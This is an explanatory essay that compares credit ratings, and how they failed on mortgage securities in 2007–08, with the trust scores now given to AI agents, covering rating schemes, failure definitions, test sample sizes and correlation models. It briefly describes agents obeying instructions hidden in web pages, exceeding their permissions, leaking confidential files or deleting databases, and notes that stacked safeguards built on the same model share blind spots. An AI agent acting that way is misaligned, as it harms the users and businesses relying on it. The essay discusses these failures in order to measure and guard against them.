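# What credit rating failures teach about trust scores for AI agents

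## Credit ratings, their failure in 2007 and 2008, and the trust scores now given to AI agents

A credit rating is an opinion, usually written as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors, banks and regulators rely on these grades because most of them can't practically examine borrowers themselves. Since 2025, several companies and standards writers have begun to rate AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that takes actions toward a goal, such as editing a company's code, answering its email or buying goods for a customer. A trust score, or trust grade, is a number or letter that a third party assigns to an agent, meant to show how safely and reliably it will behave.

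Some of the people building trust scores for AI agents compare them to credit ratings. The comparison is useful because credit ratings have a record of more than a century. That record includes the failure of 2007 and 2008, when the top grade proved badly misleading for a huge class of mortgage securities.

### What a bond rating is and who wants one

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell in pieces. The issuer, the company or government that sells the bond, promises to pay interest and to return the principal on a fixed date. A bond rating grades the risk that the issuer will fail to pay. The best-known scale, from Standard & Poor's (S&P), runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to D, which marks a borrower already in default. Pluses and minuses divide most of the letter grades further, and one step on this finer scale is a notch. Grades of BBB- and above count as investment grade,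 and those below it are speculative, or "junk".

Credit ratings rank bonds by their risk of default. An AA bond should default less often than an A bond, but the letters alone don't show how often either will. The agencies prefer to call their ratings "opinions". According to *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, they use the word because it lets them claim the free-speech protection of a publisher when investors sue.

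A pension fund may hold the bonds of several hundred issuers. To judge each one, it would have to read the accounts, understand the industry and keep doing so for the ten or twenty years that a bond may run. A rating agency can do that work once for thousands of buyers. Issuers know their own finances far better than any buyer does, and they have every reason to present them favorably. Sound borrowers also benefit from a credible outside rating, because buyers who cannot tell sound borrowers from weak ones will demand a high interest rate from both. Buyers and issuers therefore both have reason to pay for ratings, and each group has done so at different times over the past century.

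John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroad bonds. Poor's followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. All four sold their ratings to investors in manuals, an arrangement now known as investor-pays. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to issuer-pays, in which the seller of the bond pays the agency to rate it. This created a conflict of interest, because an agency might inflate a rating to keep a client from going to a competitor.

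By that time the grades had an official role, because US bank regulators had tied their rules to them since 1936. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, decided to use ratings to set how much capital brokers must hold. It then had to deal with the risk that a bogus firm would sell AAA grades to whoever would pay, a problem that anyone who relies on agent scores now faces too. The SEC created a new category, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), and placed Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. According to the Mercatus Center history, the SEC set no criteria for joining. It admitted four more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers had brought the number back to the original three by the end of 2000. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites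 estimates that these three firms issue about 98 percent of all credit ratings and collect 90 percent of the revenue.

### How the top grade failed on mortgages

The failure came in structured finance, where a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool that take losses in a fixed order. In a mortgage-backed security, the loans are home mortgages, often thousands of them, and each class of claim is called a tranche. Investors are paid from the homeowners' monthly payments. When some homeowners stop paying, the junior tranche loses money first, then the one above it, and the senior tranche last. Because the lower tranches absorbed the first losses, a pool of risky loans could produce securities rated AAA, the highest grade. In a typical deal built from subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit histories), the agencies rated between 80 and 95 percent of the value AAA.

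The remaining tranches paid more interest but were hard to sell. Bankers sold them to collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which pooled lower-rated tranches from many deals and sold new tranches backed by the pool. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, wrote in its 2011 final report that CDOs, previously obscure, transformed the mortgage market by creating demand for these lower-rated tranches. The agencies rated CDOs too, and again gave a large part of each one a rating of AAA.

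Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a June 2010 staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. Starting in July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these securities to junk, a fall of at least ten notches (AAA to BB+), according to the Senate investigators' report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Investors who had relied on a AAA rating instead of assessing the risk of default themselves found, within a year or two, that the same agencies now classed their securities as speculative. After the first mass downgrades, prices plummeted and the market for trading these securities collapsed.

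Buyers had trusted the ratings partly because of regulation, which made highly rated securities cheaper for banks to hold, and partly because of the agencies' reputation. The agencies had a generally good record on corporate and government bonds, and buyers extended that trust to mortgage securities, even when those securities paid a higher yield than corporate bonds with the same grade. Such a gap in yield usually suggests that some investors doubt the risk is equal. An AAA grade on a mortgage security also rested on far less evidence than one on a corporate bond. Moody's had been watching companies repay or default on bonds since 1909, but the great expansion of subprime lending fell within a single housing boom, from the late 1990s to mid-2006, so there was little experience of how these loans would perform when house prices fell.

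### The scores agents get now

No rater of AI agents has a position like that of Moody's in credit ratings. The schemes published so far fall into roughly four kinds, which grade quite different things even though their numbers and letters look similar.

Of these trust scores, RiskRubric looks the most like a bond rating. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes guidance on computer security. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) presented it as a report card with letter grades from A to F. At launch it covered more than 40 AI models, with monthly updates. Each model was tested with over 1,000 prompts to check whether its answers stayed consistent and over 200 adversarial prompts designed to make it misbehave. The grades are meant for company security chiefs, who must decide whether engineers may use a given model. The basic grades are free to browse.

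These grades covered only models, though, and a model is only one part of an agent. A model that refuses a harmful request in a test may still do damage once it has access to a mailbox and a payment card and someone emails it a malicious instruction. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, acknowledged that assessing only the model leaves a substantial part of the attack surface unmeasured. A second version would therefore extend the grades to agents, tested on carrying out whole tasks, and to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to models. It would also drop a component for the developer's reputation and add one for "excessive agency", which measures whether the system stays within its assigned scope.

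The Alliance would govern the method while outside firms run the tests, beginning with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reported from the company's own account that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for the new version, so one of the scorers helped write the scoring rules. The Alliance does require scorers to disclose when they grade their own product or an affiliate's. It scheduled the new platform for the third quarter of 2026, and when it announced the change in June, RiskRubric letter grades for agents were still only planned.

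Experian, one of the large consumer credit bureaus that keep files on how people repay their debts, uses live monitoring instead of a test. On April 30, 2026, Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust, a service for businesses that receive orders from shopping agents. Experian first verifies a consumer's identity and links that person, their device and the agent. It then issues a digital token in real time, attesting to the person's identity and the transaction's fraud risk. A registry also keeps a trust score for the agent, which is updated from the agent's behaviour and other risk signals. In Experian's example, a shopper asks an agent to find noise-cancelling headphones and approves the purchase, and the service then helps the shop confirm that the agent acts for a real, verified person.

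That is a narrower question than whether the agent is safe. An agent acting for a verified person could pass every identity check and still buy the wrong headphones. Experian has since added partners to cover more than identity, but public evidence that the scores work has so far grown more slowly than the list of partners. The network company Akamai joined in May. FinTech Global's *Experian adds Akamai to AI agent trust ecosystem* (2026) describes the registry's scores as scores for "human-bonded" agents, which suggests that an agent with no verified person behind it would not get one. DataDome, which monitors what an agent does during a visit to a website, joined on October 1 to address the risk that an attacker might take over a properly verified agent halfway through a session. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the release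 gave no price, availability date or launch customer for the combined service, and no audit for any of DataDome's performance figures.

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents as a buyer would find them on the market, in ten classes that included coding tools, browser agents and general assistants. Its AIRQ framework measures how easily an attacker could compromise an agent, how much damage the compromised agent could do, and how effective its defences are. The composite score rewards capability that comes with matching defences. The framework is meant for corporate buyers, security teams and agent developers. Only 11 percent of the agents combined broad capabilities with strong defences, while 40 percent had the capabilities without the defences. Public evidence supported only 17 percent of the credit given for defences, so a buyer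 would have to take most of the rest on trust.

Their advice to score every agent twice, once as the developer ships it and once as the customer has set it up, matters for any agent rating. Scores for the same product were often points apart, and the gap could exceed the difference between whole classes of agent. A deployed agent's behavior depends on its configuration, the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools and permissions. A grade attached to a product name leaves it unclear which configuration earned it.

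Adversa AI, the company behind AIRQ, calls it the first independent security rating for AI agents in its press release, *AIRQ* (2026). The same release describes the company's business as attacking agents to find their weaknesses and protecting them in operation, so "independent" can only mean independent of the agents' developers. A firm that sells protection stands to gain when buyers conclude that most agents lack it. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and AIRQ publishes its weights and scoring rules so that others can check them. But neither the issuer-pays nor the investor-pays model covers this conflict, in which the rater earns its money by selling the remedy.

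The last kind of score has no central rater. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries where those who have dealt with an agent can post feedback about it. People can fake this raw feedback, and it is hard to compare across registries. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft method from the group Hashgraph Online, combines 17 inputs into one number from 0 to 100. One input is the volume and sentiment of ERC-8004 feedback. Others include uptime, marketplace success rates, downloads and benchmark results. The score is for registries and marketplaces that list agents, models and tools, and for users comparing entries across them.

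The score is attractive because anyone can recompute it. In the published example, an agent has components of 99.7 for uptime, 73.1 for marketplace credibility, 92.3 and 85 for two checks on its outputs, and 86 on an arithmetic test that counts half. The weighted mean is 393.1 divided by 4.5, or 87.4, which matches the score shown. But a score that anyone can recompute may still measure the wrong thing. None of those five components records whether the agent ever exceeded its permissions or cost somebody money. The heaviest default weight in the catalogue, six times that of the ERC-8004 feedback, goes to results in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Those votes are evidence that people like a model's answers, and perhaps that the model is capable, but they are much weaker evidence that it behaves safely.

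### Bond ratings and consumer credit scores

"Credit rating" can also mean a consumer credit score, which a lender checks before approving a car loan or a credit card. Bond rating agencies grade a small number of large issuers, who usually pay for the ratings, while credit bureaus score millions of borrowers and sell the scores to lenders. The larger number of borrowers makes it easier for a bureau to tell whether its scores are accurate. Suppose a bureau gives 100,000 people the same score, which implies that 3 percent of them will fall seriously behind within a year. If 6,000 do so instead of about 3,000, the bureau will soon find out. But an agency with 200 highly rated companies may see no default among them for years, whether its grades are good or bad.

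Hood (2026), *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, models trust scores for agents on consumer credit scores, although the relevant section is titled "Credit Rating Analogy". AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. The specification is an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has a single author, and no working group has adopted it. Its third revision is dated October 30, 2026, and expires in May 2027. Hood is open about which parts are unfinished.

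Hood adapts the credit bureaus' system to agents piece by piece. A permanent agent ID replaces the Social Security number, and logs of an agent's actions and reports from other agents replace payment history. The resulting score is a number from 0 to 1, timestamped and digitally signed by whoever computed it. A new agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60 until evidence accumulates. Each scorer's formula is proprietary, as FICO's is. Several scorers may grade the same agent differently, and users choose which to believe. Hood invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to take part and argues that what they have built over decades, including data pipelines and dispute procedures, will transfer to agents.

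Some of it may well transfer. The harder matter is whether agents meet the conditions that make consumer scores work.

| Condition | Bond rating | Consumer credit score | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things graded | Comparatively few, many of them large | Millions of people | About a hundred products in AIRQ; potentially one agent per shopper at Experian |
| Usual payer | Issuer | Lender | No settled practice |
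| Failure | A missed payment that the contract defines | A missed payment that the contract defines | No common definition |
| Frequency of failure | Rare among high grades | Frequent enough to count | Small errors may be frequent; severe harm is rarer |
| Continuity | The issuer usually changes slowly | The history follows the person | An update can change the agent overnight |

A company that scores AI agents may have as many records as a credit bureau, but those records are not equivalent to records of separate borrowers. Suppose a shopping product has a million users and each user's copy gets its own score. The copies may all run the same model with the same instructions, in which case a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. The million records may then provide little more evidence about how often such products fail than a single case would.

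Outcomes are also harder to define for agents than for loans. A loan contract fixes an amount and a date, so a missed payment is hard to dispute, and the lender who lost the money has a record of it. The nearest equivalents in Hood's draft are logged events, such as an agent exceeding its permitted scope or overspending its budget. A scorer could count these, and they would probably be frequent enough to check a score against. But an agent can stay within its permissions and still do harm, for instance by sending a confidential file to the wrong customer from an account it was allowed to use. The draft specifies the score's range, signature and timestamp, but leaves open how to turn an agent's behavioural history, the counterpart of a borrower's payment history, into a number.

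Another difficulty is that an agent's underlying model can change. Hood's scheme scores an agent with long service and a clean history higher than a newcomer. This is sensible for a person who has repaid debts for twenty years, but much less so for an agent whose developer recently replaced the model.

A credit bureau also has little reason to inflate any one borrower's score, because the borrower is not its customer and no single borrower matters to its income. The developer of a rated AI agent, however, is in a position like that of a bond issuer. Some developers are large companies to which a good grade matters a great deal, and they could pay for one.

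The consumer model therefore fits best where an agent repeats the same kind of small transaction and someone outside the developer records what went wrong, as a shop does with disputed purchases. For an agent that runs a company's servers or reads its legal files, the failures that matter are rare and severe. Its rater is in a position closer to that of Moody's in 2006, rating a new product with hardly any record of how it behaves under stress. The rater also lacks a contract that defines failure, which Moody's had.

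## Saying what a grade predicts and checking it against what happens

No contract defines failure for an AI agent, so whoever rates agents has to define it before choosing tests or a formula. The definition needs an event, an exposure and a period. For a corporate bond rating, the event is default, the exposure is a company that holds the rating, and the period is often one year. Anyone can then check a grade such as BB by counting how many of the companies that held it on January 1 had defaulted by December 31.

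### What a bond rating refers to

Even default has to be defined carefully. S&P Global Ratings (2024) lowers a bond's rating to D when the issuer misses a payment, unless it expects the money within five business days, or within a stated grace period of up to 30 days. A bankruptcy filing normally counts as a default too, as does a distressed restructuring, in which a struggling company gives its lenders materially less than it originally promised. In S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), 59 percent of the 145 corporate defaults in 2024 were distressed restructurings. A rater that left them out would have reported about 59 defaults instead of 145.

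S&P and Moody's also grade somewhat different things. In a guide to its own definitions, S&P Global Ratings (2009) calls the likelihood of default the "centerpiece" of creditworthiness. Moody's grades take in the expected loss as well, according to Moody's' *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023). Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors then lose. Suppose bond X has a 2 percent chance of default and investors would lose 20 percent of their money, while bond Y has a 1 percent chance and they would lose 80 percent. Y is safer if you count defaults. X is safer if you count expected loss, at 0.4 percent against 0.8. (In practice the two scales are closer than this, because S&P makes some allowance for recovery on weaker bonds.)

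Agent raters face the same choice between counting failures and estimating expected loss, and it matters more for them. One agent might misfile an email once in every 50 tasks, while another might delete a company's database once in every 10,000. A plain count of failures makes the second agent look far safer. Ranking them by expected loss could easily reverse the order, but that loss is hard to estimate because the damage from a single agent action has no ceiling, whereas a bondholder can lose no more than the amount invested. A rater would probably do better to count one narrowly defined kind of severe event and report small errors separately.

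Neither agency attaches a default rate to its letter grades. Moody's explains that default rates jump in recessions and fall back afterwards, so if it tied each grade to a fixed rate, it would have to downgrade huge numbers of companies and then reverse the downgrades. That argument is fair, but it is also convenient for the agency, because without a stated rate no one can fault it for missing its target.

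Some of Moody's models, including those for structured finance, still need a default rate for each grade, and for these Moody's uses a fixed table it built in 1989. It based the ten-year rates for four middle and lower grades on historical corporate default rates, set the rates for two of the highest grades (Aaa and Aa2) below the historical rates, and interpolated the rest. Moody's describes the table as highly stylized and not intended to match actual performance. As of 2023, Moody's had never published a revision.

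### How corporate ratings have done

To check its ratings, S&P Global Ratings records the grade of every rated company at the start of each year, then counts which ones default before the year ends. Because it uses the grades from the start of the year, downgrading a company a week before it defaults doesn't improve the agency's results. The results now cover 44 years.

| S&P grade | Average one-year default rate, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year |
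|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

The most basic test is whether companies with worse grades default more often. On average they do, at every step down the scale. In 37 of the 44 individual years, no grade had a higher default rate than the grade below it. In five of the other seven years, only one or two investment-grade companies defaulted, which was enough to put one grade out of order.

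S&P uses a Gini ratio to measure how well its ratings rank companies by their risk of default. The ratio is 100 percent if every company that later defaults was rated lower than every company that doesn't, and zero if the defaulters are scattered at random among the grades. It averages 82.9 percent over one year and 69.2 percent over seven.

This is the strongest evidence that letter grades can carry information about rare failures. S&P compiled the data on its own ratings, but corporate defaults are hard to hide. A bigger reservation is that much of the predictive success comes from the lowest grades. Of the 130 companies rated at the start of 2024 that defaulted during the year, 97 were already in the CCC/C category. Recognizing a company that is running out of money is much easier than telling an A from an AA, whose average default rates differ by only 0.03 percentage points.

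Ratings are much worse at keeping the same meaning from one year to the next. Of the companies rated B, 0.25 percent defaulted in 2007 and 10.87 percent in 2009. BBB companies in 2002 defaulted about four times as often as B companies did in 2007, although BBB is two full letter grades safer. So a B rating is a good guide to which companies are riskier than others in the same year, but it doesn't reliably predict how many will default. S&P Global Ratings warns readers against treating the historical average default rate as a probability of default.

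The default rate for a grade also depends on the period it covers. No company rated AAA at the start of a year has defaulted during that year. Over five years, S&P Global puts the default rate at 0.34 percent, because a company has time to be downgraded before it defaults. If a rater doesn't state the period, readers can't tell which of these rates the grade stands for.

*Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) tested whether a Moody's grade means the same thing for different kinds of debt. According to the summary in the Review of Finance, which published the study, default frequencies for A-rated bonds between 1980 and 2010 were 0.51 percent for companies, zero for the sampled municipal bonds, 4.13 percent for financial firms and 26.97 percent for structured finance. S&P's ratings show a gap too. Its five-year default rate for AAA structured finance is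 3.49 percent, about ten times the corporate figure, although its president told Congress in 2011 that the agency had always had one consistent scale. Moody's now adds "(sf)" to its structured finance ratings to warn that they may not behave like corporate ratings with the same letter.

Some defenders of the agencies judge ratings only by whether lower grades default more often. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, followed mortgage securities rated in 2006 for ten years. By 2016, 22 percent of those with the top grade had defaulted, compared with 46, 68 and 82 percent for successively lower bands. Mandel counts this ordering as a success for the ratings, but it was little help to someone who bought the top grade to avoid defaults. The ordering also did not hold between products. In Mandel's figures, high-grade mortgage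 securities (the band just below the top) defaulted slightly more often than CDOs rated below investment grade.

A company choosing an agent is in much the same position as that buyer. A ranking is enough if the company has already decided to use some agent and only wants the best of five. But to decide whether to give any agent access to its bank account, it needs to know roughly how often things go wrong.

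### A definition that could work for agents

A grade for an office agent might read like this:

> Grade B: in this configuration and on the listed kinds of task, the agent will take fewer than 1 unauthorized irreversible action per 1,000 tasks over the 90 days after the grade date.

Each term needs a clear definition. "Unauthorized" could cover any action that exceeds the agent's permissions, breaks an instruction, or affects a person or record the task didn't concern. A definition based on permissions alone would miss a confidential file sent to the wrong customer. "Irreversible" could mean that the user can't restore the earlier state within a day with ordinary tools, which would include most payments, sent emails and deletions without a backup. A task should be one request from start to finish. Otherwise a developer could make the failure rate look tiny by counting every click as a task.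 The grade should also lapse if the developer changes the configuration before the 90 days end.

Those rules make the grade testable. Suppose the agent completes 20,000 tasks during the period. At the highest rate the grade allows, it would take about 20 unauthorized irreversible actions. If the log contains 35, the grade was too high, because the chance of seeing that many at the allowed rate is well under 1 percent.

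By contrast, no outcome can count against a grade that stands for "strong safety" without naming an event. If an agent with an A sends a customer's money to a fraudster, its rater might honestly reply that the A referred to data leaks, to typical use, or to the quality of the agent's defences on the day of the test. Neither buyers nor the rater can then find out whether the rater is any good. The score of 87.4 in Hashgraph Online's published example has this problem, because the method doesn't imply any particular number of failures for an agent with that score. Even a rater that only wants to rank agents has to name an event, because it needs to count failures, as S&P counts defaults.

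For attacks, it makes more sense to count successful attacks per 1,000 attempts than harm per 1,000 tasks, and to estimate separately how many attempts a customer should expect. If criminals discover that a shopping agent obeys instructions hidden in web pages, harm per 1,000 tasks may rise tenfold in a week even though the agent hasn't changed.

Agent ratings will also need the cross-category test that the credit agencies failed. A rater that gives a B to both a coding agent and a browser agent should check whether the two groups fail about equally often. If they don't, it should use separate, clearly labeled scales.

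### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a rater runs an agent through 60 test scenarios and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 60 times. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

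Passing all 60 scenarios is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4.9 percent, or 49 failures per 1,000 tasks. The grade B above allows fewer than 1 per 1,000. To support that grade at the same level of confidence, the rater needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, since 0.999^*n* falls to 0.05 when *n* is about 3,000. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 divided by *n*. If one trial fails, the rater needs about 4,700 trials in total.

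Good agents can also fail such a test by bad luck. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the failure rate the grade allows, still has about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. A rater that wants to avoid rejecting such agents has to plan for more trials from the start.

A test with 3,000 prompts may contain far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If a rater writes 60 scenarios and rewords each of them 50 times, an agent that handles one version will probably handle most of the others, so the evidence may be little stronger than the original 60 would provide. Any limit the test places on the failure rate also applies only to tasks like the ones tested. RiskRubric launched with a little over 200 adversarial prompts per model. A model that resisted all of 200 such prompts could still fail on up to 1.5 percent of similar ones, and we would know little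 about its resistance to other kinds of attack.

Testing alone quickly becomes impractical for checking claims about the worst events. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 database deletion per 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 trials without a deletion. Credit agencies got their numbers by tracking well over a thousand companies a year for 44 years. Agent raters may be able to gather evidence faster, since a popular product could complete 300,000 tasks in days, long before its next major update, but somebody has to record how those tasks turned out.

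### The missing record of outcomes

Very little of this information is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what was available on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card, a published safety and evaluation document, for the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Nine had reported results on capability benchmarks.

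The researchers ran no tests of their own, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. Some developers may well have results that they keep private, but buyers and outside raters can't use those.

The record of known failures is even thinner. Staufer and colleagues list eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns, while *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the University of Cambridge's press release on the same research, counts five. Neither figure can be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks those agents completed. An empty entry also means little, because an agent that no one has examined would have a clean record. Perplexity's browser agent Comet has documented vulnerabilities because security researchers looked for them.

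Insurers face the same gap, and they have more reason than most to want it filled because they can't set a premium without some idea of how often losses happen and how large they are. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, generative AI fails outright on three of the nine criteria that insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable: loss frequency, maximum possible loss, and the insurer's ability to see what its customers are running. More than 60 US insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests.

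A few specialists insure AI systems. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. Such a policy is closer to a proper grade than most trust scores are, because an insurance contract has to state which event triggers a payment.

CSIS proposes an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the other three depend on. The database would help insurers, but it would need to contain more than a list of incidents to calibrate grades.

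The largest gap would be the number of tasks each agent has done. Ten reported deletions are alarming if an agent has done 5,000 tasks and much less so if it has done 50 million, and usually only the developer or the company running the agent knows that number. Each report would also need the configuration, the cost of the damage, and the grade in force before the incident, so that a rater couldn't lower the grade afterwards and claim to have predicted the failure. Incidents with a common cause would need to be linked. Almost all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one faulty model update could produce a thousand reports that should count as little more than one when estimating a failure rate.

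The reports can't all come from developers, because a developer that logs failures carefully would then look worse than one that never checks. Developers often couldn't supply all the reports anyway. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every way a customer will use an agent, and the customer can't inspect the model. Customers and other people affected by an agent's mistakes would have to be able to file reports too.

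Finally, the record has to follow every graded agent for the full 90 days, even if its developer withdraws it from rating. Six of the companies that defaulted in 2024 had once been rated by S&P but were unrated on January 1, so the yearly default rates exclude them. A developer could deliberately keep an agent's failures out of the record in the same way, by withdrawing it after a bad month.

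## How the models behind AAA mortgage ratings failed

A rater without a long record of outcomes usually has to estimate failure rates with a model. The credit rating agencies used models to decide how much of a subprime mortgage deal deserved a AAA rating. Even with just two loans, where the arithmetic can be done by hand, a modest mistake about the loans becomes a large mistake about the safest claim on them.

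### How two risky loans can back one safe claim

Suppose a bank holds two $1 loans. Each has a 10 percent chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The bank pools the loans and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first dollar of losses, so it pays out only if both borrowers repay. The senior claim loses money only if both default.

If the defaults are independent, the chance that both loans default is 10 percent times 10 percent, or 1 percent, so the senior claim fails a tenth as often as either loan. The risk moves to the junior claim, which fails 19 percent of the time. Together the two claims still lose 20 cents on average, as the loans would. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses this example and then adds a third loan and a third claim. The most senior claim now fails 0.1 percent of the time and the middle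 one 2.8 percent, so two thirds of the money is in claims that are safer than the loans behind them.

All of this depends on how strongly the defaults move together. The default correlation, ρ, is 0 if the loans default independently and 1 if they always default together. If each loan defaults with probability *p*, then:

chance that both default = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Default rate of each loan | Default correlation | Chance that the senior claim loses |
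|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |

If an analyst assumes the first row and the last row is true, the loans are only twice as risky as expected, but the senior claim is twelve times as risky.

An error in the correlation is also easy to miss. With a 10 percent default rate, the pool loses 20 cents on average whether the correlation is 0 or 1, so an agency could predict average losses perfectly and still get the senior claim badly wrong. The agencies' long experience with company bonds was little help because they had rated each company separately and had never needed to know how often companies would default together.

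The same formula applies to safeguards on an AI agent. Suppose a filter misses 10 percent of harmful actions, and a second AI model that reviews the agent's plans also misses 10 percent. Together they miss 1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but 5.5 percent if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. Two safeguards built on the same underlying model will probably share some blind spots. A rater that multiplies their miss rates repeats the error in the table's first row.

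### The Gaussian copula and the size of the AAA tranche

A real CDO might hold a hundred or more assets, too many to work out every combination of defaults by hand, so the agencies simulated defaults instead. According to Coval and colleagues, the CDO software from Fitch, Moody's and S&P used versions of the Gaussian copula, a method for combining individual default risks into one joint distribution.

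For each loan, the computer draws a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loan defaults if the number falls below a threshold. For a loan with a 10 percent default rate the threshold is −1.28, because a tenth of all draws fall below it. The draws for different loans are correlated, and in the simplest version each one is a mixture of two parts:

*X* = √*r* × *M* + √(1 − *r*) × *Z*

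*M* is the same for every loan in a given run and stands for the state of the economy. *Z* differs from loan to loan and stands for the borrower's own luck. A higher *r* gives the economy more weight. (This *r* is the correlation between the draws, which is higher than the correlation between the defaults. For two loans with 10 percent default rates, an *r* of 0.5 gives a 3.2 percent chance that both default, equivalent to a default correlation of about 0.25.)

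The choice of *r* largely determines how much a pool loses in a bad run. For example, a large pool might hold loans that each have a 5 percent chance of default, with investors recovering half the value of any that default. In about one run in 44, the economy is at least two standard deviations worse than average. At exactly two standard deviations, an *r* of 0.05 means that 11 percent of the loans default and the pool loses 5.5 percent of its value. With an *r* of 0.20, 20 percent default and the pool loses 10 percent. A tranche protected against losses of up to 6 percent of the pool's value would therefore lose money with an *r* of 0.20 but not with an *r* of 0.05.

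The method assumes that one fixed correlation can describe the link between two borrowers in good times and bad. In a housing crash that link probably gets stronger, since falling prices leave many owners owing more than their homes are worth, and lenders stop refinancing them all at about the same time. A high enough correlation could have partly accounted for this, but the agencies estimated it from data that came mostly from years when house prices rose.

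*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how the simulation then set the size of the AAA tranche. The agency first decides how rarely such a tranche may lose money. Fitch allowed a 0.08 percent chance of loss over seven years, or 1 in 1,250. The analyst then finds the loss that the pool exceeds in only that share of the simulated runs. If that loss is 30 percent, the lower tranches must be able to absorb it, so at most 70 percent of the deal can be AAA. A separate cash-flow analysis checks that the AAA investors would receive their payments on time under various combinations of interest rates, recovery rates and default timing.

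Nobody could have checked a figure like 1 in 1,250 against experience. To support it at the usual 95 percent confidence, an agency would have needed about 3,750 independent pools that each went seven years without a loss to the AAA tranche, but the pools were not independent because they all depended on the same national housing market.

### Claims on other pools' junior tranches

Bankers could also pool the risky junior claims and repeat the process. Each junior claim in the two-loan pools above fails 19 percent of the time. If a banker combines the junior claims from two such pools, a new senior claim loses money only if both fail. If all the loans default independently, that happens 3.6 percent of the time, which makes the new claim safer than the original loans. Coval and colleagues call a CDO built from other CDOs' tranches a CDO-squared.

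The second round needs another assumption, about how closely the two pools move together. If the correlation between the junior claims is 0.5, the new senior claim fails 11 percent of the time. If the junior claims always fail together, the new senior claim fails 19 percent of the time, so it is no safer than they are.

Coval and colleagues tested a larger version by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. The default correlation was 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. In each pool, a junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche took the next 6 percent and a senior tranche held the remaining 88 percent. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it the same way. The table shows the grades the tranches would earn (without pluses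 and minuses), first under the original assumptions and then with one of them changed.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.40 | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | Default rate 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, single pool | BBB | BB | B | CCC | CC |
| Senior, single pool | AAA | A | AAA | A | BBB |
| Middle, CDO-squared | AAA | B | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
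| Senior, CDO-squared | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

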